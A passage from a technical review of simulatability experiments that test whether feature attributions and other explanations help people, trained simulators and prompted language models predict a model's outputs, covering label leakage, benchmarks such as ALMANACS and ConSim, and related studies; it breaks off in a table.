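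Participants predicted better with each of the four types of explanation than with none, by 1.7 to 4.2 points. If the predictions are treated as independent, the interval for even the largest difference is about −0.5 to 9 points, which includes zero. The true uncertainty may be greater, since each participant made 40 predictions in a row with the same word pair and type of explanation.

The contrast had a clearer effect on opinions. Participants called ordinary ablation useful 46.5% of the time and contrastive ablation 64.9% of the time. These judgements were related to accuracy, unlike the ratings in Hase and Bansal's study. With contrastive ablation, participants were right 70.5% of the time when they found the explanation useful and 53.7% when they didn't. Part of this gap may reflect how difficult the sentences were. People made most of their errors when nothing in the sentence favoured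 either word, as often happened with "son" and "brother", so no highlight could have helped much.

Participants made their predictions while looking at highlights that explained the word GPT-2 had chosen. Yin and Neubig considered label leakage a minor concern because an attribution doesn't name the output. But if the highlight marks "she" as supporting the model's choice between "actor" and "actress", a participant can infer that the choice was "actress". Part of any gain could come from such inferences, which wouldn't help a user who can already see the model's answer and wants to predict its response to another sentence.

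### How people read coloured words

Even an accurate attribution can mislead if people misread the display. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 50 crowdworkers saw 150 short sentences from reviews. A deeper red behind a word meant a higher score. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one particular word in each sentence was to the model. The scores were random, so a word's length or meaning gave no information about its score.

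Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but other properties mattered too:

- Ratings rose with a word's length, up to about eight letters, and then fell. The rise may occur because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
- The same colour received lower ratings in longer sentences.
- Strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated what they themselves found important.
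- Ratings drifted upwards over the course of the 150 sentences.

One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Attributions are supposed to reveal this kind of surprising dependence, so it is a problem if readers discount it.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 people and German sentences, then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three experiments, but the effects of the other factors varied. The researchers also tried two remedies. Replacing the colours with bars of equal width above the words removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the predicted errors removed the upward drift but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

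A word's neighbours also affect how important it seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) gave 100 people a similar task with sentences from Wikipedia. With random scores, a word's rating moved towards the score of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase and the rated word had a moderate colour. In "Newport County", for example, a dark "Newport" could make "County" seem more important than its own colour indicated. If the two words weren't part of the same phrase, the effect reversed, and a dark neighbour made the word seem less important.

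When Jacovi and colleagues used real scores based on Shapley values, neighbouring words again affected people's ratings, but within phrases the influence now came from the word on the right. This makes it hard to predict how people will misread a given highlight. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting.

Neither study asked people to predict a model's output, so it is unknown how much the distortions reduce simulatability. They could matter when a prediction depends on which of two similarly coloured words counted more. They can't explain Hase and Bansal's weak results for LIME, because those participants saw numerical weights instead of colours.

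### Differences in design and sample size

The three prediction experiments differ in ways that affect how to interpret their results. The last row of the table gives the smallest true effect on accuracy that each experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting. This is roughly 1.4 times the half-width of a 95% interval. The figure for Yin and Neubig is calculated as if all predictions were independent.

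| | Hase and Bansal | Arora and colleagues | Yin and Neubig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations visible while predicting | Forward: no. Counterfactual: yes, for the original input | No | Yes, for the input being predicted |
| Control for knowledge of the task | Model right on half of the items | A task that people find hard | Model right on half of the items |
| Predictions per condition | 179 to 320 | About 750 | About 800 |
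| Detectable effect | 11 to 19 points | 6 to 9 points | About 7 points |

Hiding the explanations prevents label leakage but makes the test partly one of memory. Showing them removes the need for memory but allows leakage, and it may not help people predict. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment with a model that answers questions about images, in which people could see the attributions throughout and still predicted no better. Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test is a reasonable compromise, because people can see an explanation while they predict, but the explanation is for a different input.

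Balancing the items by correctness matters a great deal. Without explanations, Yin and Neubig's participants predicted GPT-2's choice 74.5% of the time when GPT-2 was right and 48.3% when it was wrong. If GPT-2 had been right on 90% of the sentences, they would have scored about 72% without understanding the model any better. Choosing a hard task, as Arora and colleagues did, also lowers the baseline, but it may limit how much explanations can help, because participants have little knowledge to help them interpret a highlight.

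All three samples were too small to detect modest benefits reliably. Hase and Bansal averaged only four tests per combination of data and method. To have a good chance of detecting a gain of 5 points, they would have needed around 1,500 predictions per condition, about seven times as many as they had. Effects detected in small samples also tend to be exaggerated. LIME's gain on income records had to exceed about 9 points to count as significant, so the estimate of 11.3 is probably too high.

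The experiments make very large benefits for text classifiers unlikely, at least for people who have seen only a few dozen examples, but they don't show that attributions are useless for prediction. Arora and colleagues' intervals for LIME and for the linear model's own weights exclude gains in guessing accuracy of more than about 7 points.

### Studies of newer generative models

Human studies of attributions for newer generative models appear to be rare, and those from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure something other than prediction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 practitioners which highlights seemed to explain a summary better. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets people customise attributions for language models. In its evaluation, participants reported how usable the tool was, and four people who work with AI chose the most helpful explanations. Such preferences are weak evidence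 that an explanation helps people predict the model.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* asked people to predict a newer model, GPT-4, but tested explanations that the model wrote in ordinary language rather than feature attributions. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. They made 700 predictions without explanations and 700 with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 correct predictions, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

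The volunteers' comments suggest one way that people can become overconfident in their predictions. Some changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. It is not known whether highlighted words have the same effect. They may be less persuasive because they don't include an argument, but readers also have to guess why a highlighted word mattered.

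Newer experiments are lacking partly because human studies are expensive. Poché and colleagues note that such studies are hard to scale, and researchers increasingly have programs predict the model instead. Hong and Roth, for example, used a language model to make the predictions when they tested attributions for three other generative models, and they acknowledge that it may not reason as people do. In the experiment with GPT-4, a language model gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time.

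## Experiments with simulators trained on explanations

The people in the experiments above learned from at most a few dozen explained examples, but a program can learn from thousands. Researchers usually record the target model's outputs on a set of inputs, then train two copies of a simulator to reproduce them, one with explanations and one without. They then compare how accurately the two copies predict the target model's outputs on new inputs.

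### Label leakage

Label leakage is a greater danger with trained simulators than with people, because a program trained on thousands of explanations paired with outputs can learn any regular connection between them, even a meaningless one. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in explanations written in ordinary language. One question in the paper asks what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and "exhaustion" is among the options. The explanation says that such runners are likely to be exhausted, so a simulator can pick that option without reading the question.

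Their leakage-adjusted score takes four steps:

1. A simulator predicts the target model's output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. Hase and colleagues used T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, and randomly hid the input or the explanation during training so that it learned to use each.
2. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator is right from the explanation alone.
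3. Within the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, the gain is the accuracy with both minus the accuracy with the input alone.
4. The adjusted score is the plain average of the two gains, whatever the size of the groups.

In symbols, let *c* be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let *n*₁ and *n*₀ be the numbers of leaking and non-leaking examples. Then

*G*ₖ = (1/*n*ₖ) Σ [*c*(*x*, *e*) − *c*(*x*)], summed over group *k*

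adjusted score = (*G*₀ + *G*₁)/2

In this invented example, the raw gain is positive and the adjusted gain is zero:

| Group | Examples | Right from input alone | Right from both | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 64 | +20 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 8 | −20 |
| All, unadjusted | 100 | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Adjusted | | | | 0 |

The explanations helped the simulator when they gave away the answer but misled it otherwise. The raw gain doesn't show this difference because examples whose explanations give away the answer are four times as common as the others.

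The adjustment made a large difference. On common-sense questions, one target model wrote its explanation after choosing its answer, and the simulator predicted 92.3% of its answers. When Hase and colleagues treated people's answers and explanations in the same way, the simulator predicted 90.1%. The adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for people, each with an interval of about ±4 points.

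But the adjustment doesn't remove leakage from the leaking group's gain, because the simulator has access to the giveaway for only one of the two predictions being compared. Suppose 99 of 100 explanations state the answer, and the simulator is right 60% of the time without them. The leaking group gains 40 points. If the remaining explanation has no effect, the adjusted score is 20, although none of the explanations describes how the model works. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) make this objection in *Evaluating Explanations* and add that the score is undefined when every explanation leaks.

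The score also depends on the simulator. For one type of explanation, retraining the models with different random seeds changed the score from −15.8 to −5.6 and −4.7. Replacing T5 with another language model, RoBERTa, changed the score of human explanations on one task from 4.3 to −1.1.

### Highlights that encode the answer

The choice of highlighted words can give away an answer without naming it, as "she" could for "actress" in the GPT-2 experiment. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a definition that makes this precise. A highlighting method has no label leakage if

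*p*(*y* | the selected words) = *p*(*y* | the selected words, and that this method selected them)

where *y* is the label to be predicted. For example, suppose a film review contains both "funny" and "dull". Someone who sees only "funny" might think there is a 70% chance that the model called the review positive. If they also know that the method marks the words that most support the model's prediction, they can be almost certain. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that attributions computed for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is.

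Models that learn to select their own highlights have more ways to encode an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg tested the position code of their Trojan explanations and also tried to recover decisions from the highlighted text's length and its number of punctuation marks and capital letters. On news articles with four topics, these measures recovered 43% to 48% of the decisions, depending on the type of model, compared with 41% when the same measures were taken from the full text. The differences are small, but a simulator could combine many such clues.

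A highlight can even reveal the answer through the words it leaves out. If a selector marks emotional words only in negative reviews, a highlight full of prepositions indicates a positive review.

### Explanations during training only

Pruthi and colleagues prevent this kind of leakage as Hase and Bansal's forward test does, by showing the simulator explanations only during training. Any benefit must come from what the simulator learned from them about reading new inputs.

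Pruthi and colleagues' main target model was a BERT classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and was right 93.5% of the time. They used seven attribution methods, each of which highlighted the top 10% of tokens in every training review, and tried two ways of learning from the highlights.

The first, attention regularisation, encourages the simulator to put its attention on the highlighted words. If *h* is a distribution spread evenly over those words and *a* is the simulator's attention, the training objective gains a penalty

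λ · KL(*h* ‖ *a*)

where KL measures how far *a* is from *h*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second, multitask learning, has the simulator predict both the target model's output *y* and the highlight, using mostly the same parameters for both:

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*h* | *x*)

Two controls help interpret the results. One highlights random tokens. The other encodes the model's prediction by highlighting the first 10% of the tokens when it is positive and the next 10% when it is negative. A simulator given this encoding at test time could always be right.

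The first row of the table gives the simulator's accuracy without highlights, and the other rows show how many percentage points each kind of highlight added. Layer conductance, computed here at the target model's first layer, is related to integrated gradients.

| Highlights | BERT, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BERT, multitask, 4,000 reviews | Recurrent network with attention, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | Plain recurrent network, multitask, 4,000 reviews |
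|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 91.5% | 93.6% | 78.2% | 71.1% |
| Random | −0.9 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +4.7 |
| Answer code | −8.7 | −0.2 | −10.2 | +6.3 |
| LIME | −0.2 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +6.0 |
| Gradient norm | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +6.2 |
| Gradient times input | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +5.9 |
| DeepLIFT | +0.5 | −1.6 | +2.0 | +3.7 |
| Layer conductance | +0.8 | +0.5 | +3.5 | +8.4 |
| Integrated gradients | +1.1 | +0.9 | +2.6 | +7.7 |
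| Attention weights | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.9 | +7.0 |

Attention weights helped the BERT simulator most. It reached 93.9% accuracy when trained on 1,000 reviews with highlights from attention weights, compared with 92.6% when trained on 2,000 reviews without highlights. The other methods added about a percentage point or less. The target model's attention weights may have been especially useful to this simulator because the two models share an architecture, since the recurrent networks in the table gained more from layer conductance.

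The large gains in the last column are mostly not due to the attributions. Random highlights added 4.7 points and the answer code 6.3, more than LIME did. Attention weights beat random highlights by only 2.3 points. Learning a second task of almost any kind seems to have helped this simulator. This column is an exception to Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that the answer code doesn't outperform training without highlights.

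The ranking of attribution methods was stable when only technical settings of one recurrent simulator changed, such as its size and learning rate, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.95. It varied more across different simulators and ways of learning, with an average τ of 0.52. Agreement with rankings by comprehensiveness and sufficiency was weaker, with an average correlation of 0.39. LIME ranked first on both of these deletion tests, which resemble its own procedure, but it helped the BERT simulator little.

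They also tested highlights that people had made in film reviews, training the simulator to reproduce human labels. Attention regularisation raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. As they removed more of the highlights, accuracy fell steadily (correlation −0.72). This supports the method, because better highlights should help the simulator more.

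The gains in the table may also arise because highlights teach a simulator which words matter for the task. That would raise its agreement with an accurate target model even if it learned nothing specific to that model. To separate the two effects, one could measure the gain on reviews that the target model got wrong.

Pruthi and colleagues found larger gains in answering questions from Wikipedia passages. The explanations linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that referred to the same thing. Training the simulator to direct attention from one to the other raised its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the target model's answer, by 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 with 4,000. The benefit vanished with 16,000. These links are not attributions, because the target model learned to produce them from human examples. Still, the result suggests that connections between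 phrases can be more useful than a list of words.

### Single tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations* (Sun et al.) tests this idea with attributions on two tasks whose inputs have two parts. In SNLI, the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it makes the same decision about a claim and some evidence. The target models are BERT and BART, which is similar in size and has a separate component for generating text.

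For each of three attribution methods (Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients), they compare three kinds of explanation. The first scores single tokens. The second scores pairs of tokens, one from each part of the input. With Shapley values, they calculate how much one token contributes when the other is present, then the reverse, and average the two. The third scores pairs of phrases. An algorithm finds groups of strongly connected tokens and joins neighbouring tokens in a group into phrases. A phrase pair's score is based on the average score of the token pairs it contains.

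A phrase pair contains more words than a token, so showing only the top item of each explanation would give phrase pairs an unfair advantage. Sun and colleagues therefore count the distinct tokens in the top phrase pair and show the same number in the other explanations. For example, if the top pair is "plays guitar" and "is asleep", the single-token explanation shows its top four tokens, and the token-pair explanation shows enough pairs to reach four tokens.

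The simulator has the same architecture as the target model and learns from inputs with the explanation inserted. Symbols surround the selected words, along with numbers for their rank. A second simulator learns from the plain inputs. The gain is

F1(*S*ₑ(*x*ₑ), *Y*′) − F1(*S*₀(*x*), *Y*′)

where *S*ₑ and *S*₀ are the simulators with and without explanations, *x*ₑ is the input with its explanation, and *Y*′ are the target model's outputs. F1 here combines how often the simulator is right when it predicts a class with how many members of that class it finds.

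| Scores from | Unit | BERT, SNLI | BERT, FEVER | BART, SNLI | BART, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (F1) | – | 84.7 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 73.4 |
| Shapley values | Single tokens | +2.7 | +3.9 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| | Token pairs | +1.9 | +2.6 | +3.6 | +5.5 |
| | Phrase pairs | +3.2 | +3.8 | +7.9 | +7.2 |
| Attention weights | Single tokens | +1.0 | +2.2 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| | Token pairs | +0.6 | +3.9 | +4.3 | +2.5 |
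| | Phrase pairs | +2.0 | +5.2 | +7.4 | +2.7 |
| Integrated gradients | Single tokens | +1.3 | +1.7 | +5.9 | +0.7 |
| | Token pairs | +1.1 | +4.3 | +4.7 | +1.3 |
| | Phrase pairs | +4.2 | +5.1 | +6.6 | +1.8 |

Phrase pairs gave the largest gain in ten of the twelve comparisons, though the paper's text reports nine. They added an average of 4.8 points, compared with 3.1 for single tokens and 3.0 for token pairs. Their advantage depends on the attribution method. With Shapley values, phrase pairs added an average of 5.5 points and single tokens 5.4.

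The format matters about as much as the content. When Sun and colleagues listed the selected words after the input instead of marking them in place, the largest gain in the table, 8.3 points for single tokens, shrank to 3.4. With the list format, phrase pairs came first in eight of twelve comparisons. The results have no confidence intervals, and all the simulators' training and test examples come from a pool of about 4,000 per task. Even with 1,000 test examples, a 3-point difference between two simulators could be due to chance if their errors were independent.

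The same study ranks the explanation types differently on faithfulness. Phrase pairs never had the best comprehensiveness; single tokens did in seven comparisons and token pairs in the other five. On sufficiency, phrase pairs were best in seven comparisons and single tokens in three. Sun and colleagues suggest that phrases include words with no direct effect on the prediction, which lowers comprehensiveness but makes the explanation more coherent. Sufficiency doesn't fully explain the simulator's gains either. On FEVER, phrase pairs did little or no better than random selections in the sufficiency test, yet they still added 1.8 to 7.2 points to the simulator's score.

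Label leakage could have produced some of these gains, because the simulators also received explanations at test time. The choice of which words to highlight adds information, because it depends on the target model's behaviour on that input, which is what the simulator has to predict. Sun and colleagues argue that highlights, unlike free-text explanations, add no information to the input, but this is true only of the words themselves. Simulators that see random highlights in the same format, and simulators that see only the highlights, would be useful further controls. The study uses random selections to judge faithfulness but reports none for simulatability.

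### From a trained simulator to a person

Sun and colleagues cite Pruthi and colleagues for the claim that automated simulatability correlates strongly with human studies, but the experiment with people in that paper does not support this claim. Thirty crowdworkers, divided into three groups, studied 40 film reviews with the target model's predictions and highlights. They then predicted its output on 20 reviews without highlights, half of which the model had got wrong. Average accuracy was 69% after training with attention highlights, 68% with LIME and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant. With about 200 predictions per group, the interval for the difference between attention and random highlights runs from roughly −15 to 3 points. A gain as small as the BERT simulator's is therefore still possible, but the study offers no evidence that highlights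 that help a network also help people.

Hase and colleagues compared people and programs more directly, although with free-text explanations. Three of the researchers acted as simulators for 600 examples. Of the 159 explanations that corrected T5's prediction, 50 also corrected the human's, and most of the rest made no difference to it. Explanations corrected the human's prediction in 105 of the 600 examples. The rank correlation between their effects on T5 and on people was 0.29. Some explanations therefore help both people and programs, but an explanation's effect on one is a poor substitute for measuring its effect on the other in any single example.

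In machine translation, a simulator can use attributions very differently from a human reader. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) computed a grid of scores for each sentence, with a row for every source token and a column for every token of the correct translation. They fed the whole grid into a simulator's attention mechanism during both training and testing. This raised the simulator's BLEU score from 27.1 to 63.0 on one French–English test. BLEU measures overlap with the correct translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers intended this as an idealised comparison of attribution methods, and they describe the grids as an extra "memory" for reconstructing the translation. Few people, if any, could use hundreds of decimal numbers in this way.

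The ranking of methods also depended on where the scores entered the simulator. In one German–English experiment, multiplying the simulator's attention scores by the target model's attention weights added 20.0 BLEU points in the part that reads the source but subtracted 0.2 in the part that links the source to the translation. Integrated gradients added 9.6 and 2.6 points respectively. Nourbakhsh and colleagues then trained another network to reproduce the grids of scores. The more accurately this network could predict the three highest scores in each column, the more the grids helped the simulator. This suggests that the gains partly reflect how easily a network can process the scores.

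Limiting explanations to a few highlighted words, as Pruthi and colleagues do, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because people and networks learn differently. A BERT simulator can adjust millions of parameters in response to 1,000 highlighted reviews, while a person who has seen 40 may remember a handful of words. Even two programs can respond differently. Hong and Roth found that attributions written out as sentences produced gains with a prompted language model but not with a trained simulator.

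Researchers can also train the explanations themselves. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) adjusts explanations so that simulators trained on them predict the target model better, and reports that the adjusted explanations are also closer to those people would give. That makes them more plausible, but a better test would be how well people can predict the model using them.

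## Experiments with language models prompted to predict the model

A large language model can act as a simulator without further training. An experimenter writes a prompt that describes the task, usually adds some of the target model's answers with explanations, and asks what the target would answer to a new question. The simulator can use explanations written in ordinary language, but it also has extensive knowledge of its own. It may predict the target's answer by working out the right answer itself, or by using facts in an explanation that have nothing to do with the target.

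Researchers have to convert an attribution vector to text before they can put it in a prompt. They usually list the highest-scoring words or quote the highest-scoring sentence, often without the scores.

### Questions without a right answer

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark whose questions have no objective answer, which is meant to keep the simulator's own knowledge from helping. The questions cover twelve topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions, harmful requests and AI systems that seek power. Each topic has 15 templates, which are short scenarios with five gaps and 15 phrases that can fill each gap. In one template, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single patient, and the phrases determine who they are and what would follow from saving them.

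GPT-4 wrote 6,812 templates, and Mills and colleagues kept the 15 in each topic on which a simple statistical model was worst at predicting the target's answers. Each template produced 500 training questions and 50 test questions. The test questions combine phrases in new ways and use some phrases that never occur in training, so a simulator can't repeat the target's answer to a nearly identical question.

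The target models were Flan-Alpaca, with 3 billion parameters, and Vicuna, with 7 billion. For every question, the researchers recorded the probability *y* that the target would answer "yes". GPT-4 was the simulator. It read the ten most similar training questions from the same template, each with the target's probability and an explanation, and then estimated the probability *ŷ* for a test question that came without an explanation. The main score is the KL divergence between the two probabilities, averaged over the test questions:

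KL = *y* log(*y*/*ŷ*) + (1 − *y*) log[(1 − *y*)/(1 − *ŷ*)]

A perfect prediction scores 0. If the target's probability is 0.8 and the simulator predicts 0.6, the score is 0.09. A prediction of 0.95 is closer to 0.8 but scores worse, at 0.14, because the measure penalises overconfidence.

| Prediction method | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Simple statistical model | 0.11 | 0.09 |
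| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 with a similar question that got a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with the target's own explanation | 0.10 | 0.10 |

No explanation method reliably improved on the control without explanations. With scores rounded to two decimal places, integrated gradients did better than the control in 8 of the 24 combinations of topic and target model and worse in 12.

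The format of the attributions may be part of the reason. The prompt listed the 25 tokens with the largest scores, ignoring their signs, with an instruction to pay attention to them. GPT-4 therefore couldn't tell whether a token had made "yes" more or less likely. For a question about whether to postpone the production of a medicine, the list began with "post", "yes", "pon" and a question mark. Many of the listed tokens also came from the wording shared by all questions in a template rather than from the details that vary.

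Mills and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation. They replaced the target model with a formula that gives each of the five phrases a score, multiplies the scores by fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability. Without explanations, GPT-4's predictions had a divergence of 0.54. A rough description of which phrases favoured "yes" and which gaps mattered most reduced it to 0.30, and the weights and scores themselves reduced it to 0.16. Some of the remaining error probably came from arithmetic mistakes. In one example in the paper, GPT-4's own figures imply a probability of about 0.24, but it drops a minus sign and answers 0.775.

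The explanations that worked included signed contributions and a rule that also applied to other questions. The token lists included neither, so the benchmark's negative result is stronger evidence against unsigned word lists than against attribution vectors in general.

Ten people also made predictions for 375 questions from five of the topics, using the same examples as GPT-4. Overall, no explanation clearly helped them either, though attributions seemed to help with hiring decisions, where GPT-4 predicted equally well with and without explanations. GPT-4 predicted better than the people on almost every topic. All the models in this benchmark are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but later studies have seldom repeated the benchmark's check with a known formula.

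### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

Most classification tasks have right answers, which a capable simulator can often give. Poché and colleagues studied how this affects the test. They built on ConSim, a 2025 framework in which a language model is given information about a classifier in a prompt and then predicts the classifier's outputs. ConSim evaluated explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers label with words such as "dentistry". The new study also evaluated attributions and ordinary-language explanations.

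The six datasets contain biographies to sort by profession, news to sort by topic, film reviews to sort by sentiment, and short texts to sort by emotion. In each round, the simulator saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and then predicted the classifier's output on 20 others. Explanations accompanied only the first 20 texts. The researchers ran 50 rounds for each of ten settings, some of which used only three easily confused classes from a larger dataset.

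With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, LIME ranked first among ten attribution methods, but its average lead over the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. None of the 45 pairwise differences between methods was statistically significant.

Adding LIME's attributions to the prompt slightly improved Qwen's predictions. Concept explanations generally added one to three points for the simulators they helped, and attributions added less. Attributions had no significant effect on the predictions of two other simulators, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4. Attributions and most other explanations had significant negative effects on Llama-3.1-8B's predictions.

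Poché and colleagues point out that Llama was the weakest of the four simulators and that the results look more consistent without it. Llama's weakness may explain why its results differ. But excluding a simulator because its results differ will make the remaining results agree more closely.

The simulators already scored well without explanations, which left little room for improvement. Given only the task description and the class names, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Because the classifier was wrong on half of the test items, they must have matched at least 40% of its errors on those datasets, even if they matched all of its correct predictions. If they matched only 90% of its correct predictions, they matched at least 50% of its errors.

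This number is less surprising when there are three classes. A simulator that rejects the true label has only two others to choose from, so it will match the classifier's choice half the time by chance. With two classes, a simulator that always gives the true label scores exactly 0.5.

That is close to what happened with the longer film reviews, from IMDB. With only the class names, all four simulators gave the true label more than 90% of the time. Across the different prompts, they agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews. They were classifying the reviews themselves, even when given explanations. To do better, a simulator would have to learn from the highlights which words mislead the classifier, and then predict "negative" for a review that it would itself classify as positive.

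Poché and colleagues call this the shortcut hypothesis. It holds that simulators mostly rely on what they already know about the task and that explanations change few of their predictions. Several other results fit this hypothesis. Any two types of prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time, even when one contained explanations and the other only class names. Explanations helped most clearly with texts that are hard to classify, such as texts that might express anger, annoyance or neither. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where the simulator would disagree with it, generally lowered the simulator's score.

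Small gains could also mean that the explanations contain little useful information. The study's authors acknowledge that they can't fully separate these possibilities. One of their comparisons makes poor explanations a less likely cause, at least for concepts. For a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" class with terms such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with either method's explanations.

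### Hiding the class names

To prevent this shortcut, ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". The simulator can still recognize that a biography describes a surgeon, but it has to infer from the examples and explanations which label the classifier uses for surgeons.

Poché and colleagues show that this remedy allows a different kind of cheating. They invented an explanation that only names the class, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0", without describing how the classifier recognises surgeons. This explanation changed the score by only 0.002 on average when the real class names were visible, but with anonymous labels it scored highest, 0.138 above the control without explanations and 0.022 above the best genuine method.

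This is a form of label leakage, because the explanations reveal what the labels mean. The leakage-adjusted score from the previous section doesn't detect it, since that score is designed to detect explanations that give away the output for a single input, and the test texts here have no explanations. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't prevent this, because "D.D.S." and "teeth" identify a dentist just as well.

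The anonymous tests covered only concept explanations, but attributions could leak in the same way, because the highest-scoring words in a dentist's biography are likely to be about dentistry. The result also qualifies the shortcut hypothesis by showing that simulators use explanations when they can't do the task without them.

### Picking out a model's summary

Simulators can also rely on their own preferences when the target writes text. Predicting a whole summary word for word is nearly impossible, so Urban (2026), in the University of Vienna master's thesis *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, asked a simulator to recognise the target's summary among five.

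The target was DistilBART, a small model trained to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. Three of the other four summaries came from Llama 3, Flan-T5 and the BBC's own journalists, and the fourth came from a different article. The simulator was Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate text. Its prompt began with three similar articles and DistilBART's summaries of them. In some versions, the prompt also quoted the sentences or phrases of those articles that had most influenced DistilBART, according to MExGen's version of LIME.

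| Shown with the three examples | Correct choices, 200 articles |
|---|---|
| No attributions | 6.2% |
| Top sentence | 5.8% |
| Top two sentences | 6.8% |
| Top phrase of each important sentence | 4.2% |
| Top two phrases of each important sentence | 4.5% |

Random guessing would give 20%. The simulator did much worse because it chose Llama 3's summary more than 80% of the time, with or without attributions. Llama 3 wrote the longest and most detailed summaries. Developers train models like Selene Mini on human preferences, and people tend to prefer such text.

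The simulator's reasoning for an article about the Duchess of Cambridge shows the problem. The simulator correctly described DistilBART's summaries as concise and free of embellishment. It then picked Llama 3's summary, by far the longest of the five, and said it left out unnecessary details.

Urban tried several ways to weaken this preference. Without Llama 3's summaries, the simulator identified DistilBART's 32.2% of the time, and 34.6% with the top two sentences. Random guessing among the four summaries would be right 25% of the time, but the simulator almost never chose the summary of the wrong article, and guessing among the other three would be right 33% of the time. Even these scores therefore show little or no knowledge of the target.

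Showing Llama 3's summaries as examples of what the target does not write raised accuracy from 6.4% to 11.4% on a separate set of 100 articles. Adding attributions to this prompt lowered accuracy to 9.2% with sentences and 8.0% with phrases. In a simpler test that compared two summaries at a time, DistilBART's summaries won 37.3% of their comparisons without attributions and 40.2% with them. With 600 comparisons in each condition, this 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

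Attributions may also be the wrong kind of information for this task. News articles put the main facts first, so any competent model will rely on the opening sentences, and knowing that DistilBART did so doesn't help a simulator tell its summary from the others. Highlighted phrases can also mislead the simulator. For an article about a police raid, the top phrases were "possession of a Class A drug with intent to supply" and "The boys, aged 13, 15, and 16". DistilBART turned these into "three teenage boys" and "a drugs raid", while Llama 3 copied them almost exactly. A simulator that looks for the highlighted phrases in the summaries will wrongly choose Llama 3's.

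The attribution could be perfectly accurate in this case, but it identifies only the text that influenced DistilBART, not what DistilBART does with such text. Urban concludes that explanations meant to help predict a model should describe its style. The experiment used one small simulator, compressed to fit limited hardware, and a target that often invents facts. A stronger simulator or a more consistent target might give a different result.

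### Quoted sentences, single words and written reasoning

Attributions helped most in experiments on answering questions from a passage. Hong and Roth used SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage but closely resemble questions that do. They formed 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, received the first question and the target's answer to it, then predicted the target's answer to the second, including whether the target would decline to answer.

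The three target models were versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MExGen scored how much each sentence of the passage contributed to the target's first answer, then did the same for each word in the top sentence. A fixed template turned the result into an explanation, for example a statement that the model "mainly relies on" a certain sentence, quoted in full. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the top sentence and word as one fluent sentence.

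For comparison, the target models also generated their own explanations, either a short justification after the answer or a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning before the answer).

The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers the simulator predicted exactly. In the last column, the simulator is DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5-mini.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3, with DeepSeek-R1 |
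|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 | +3.9 |
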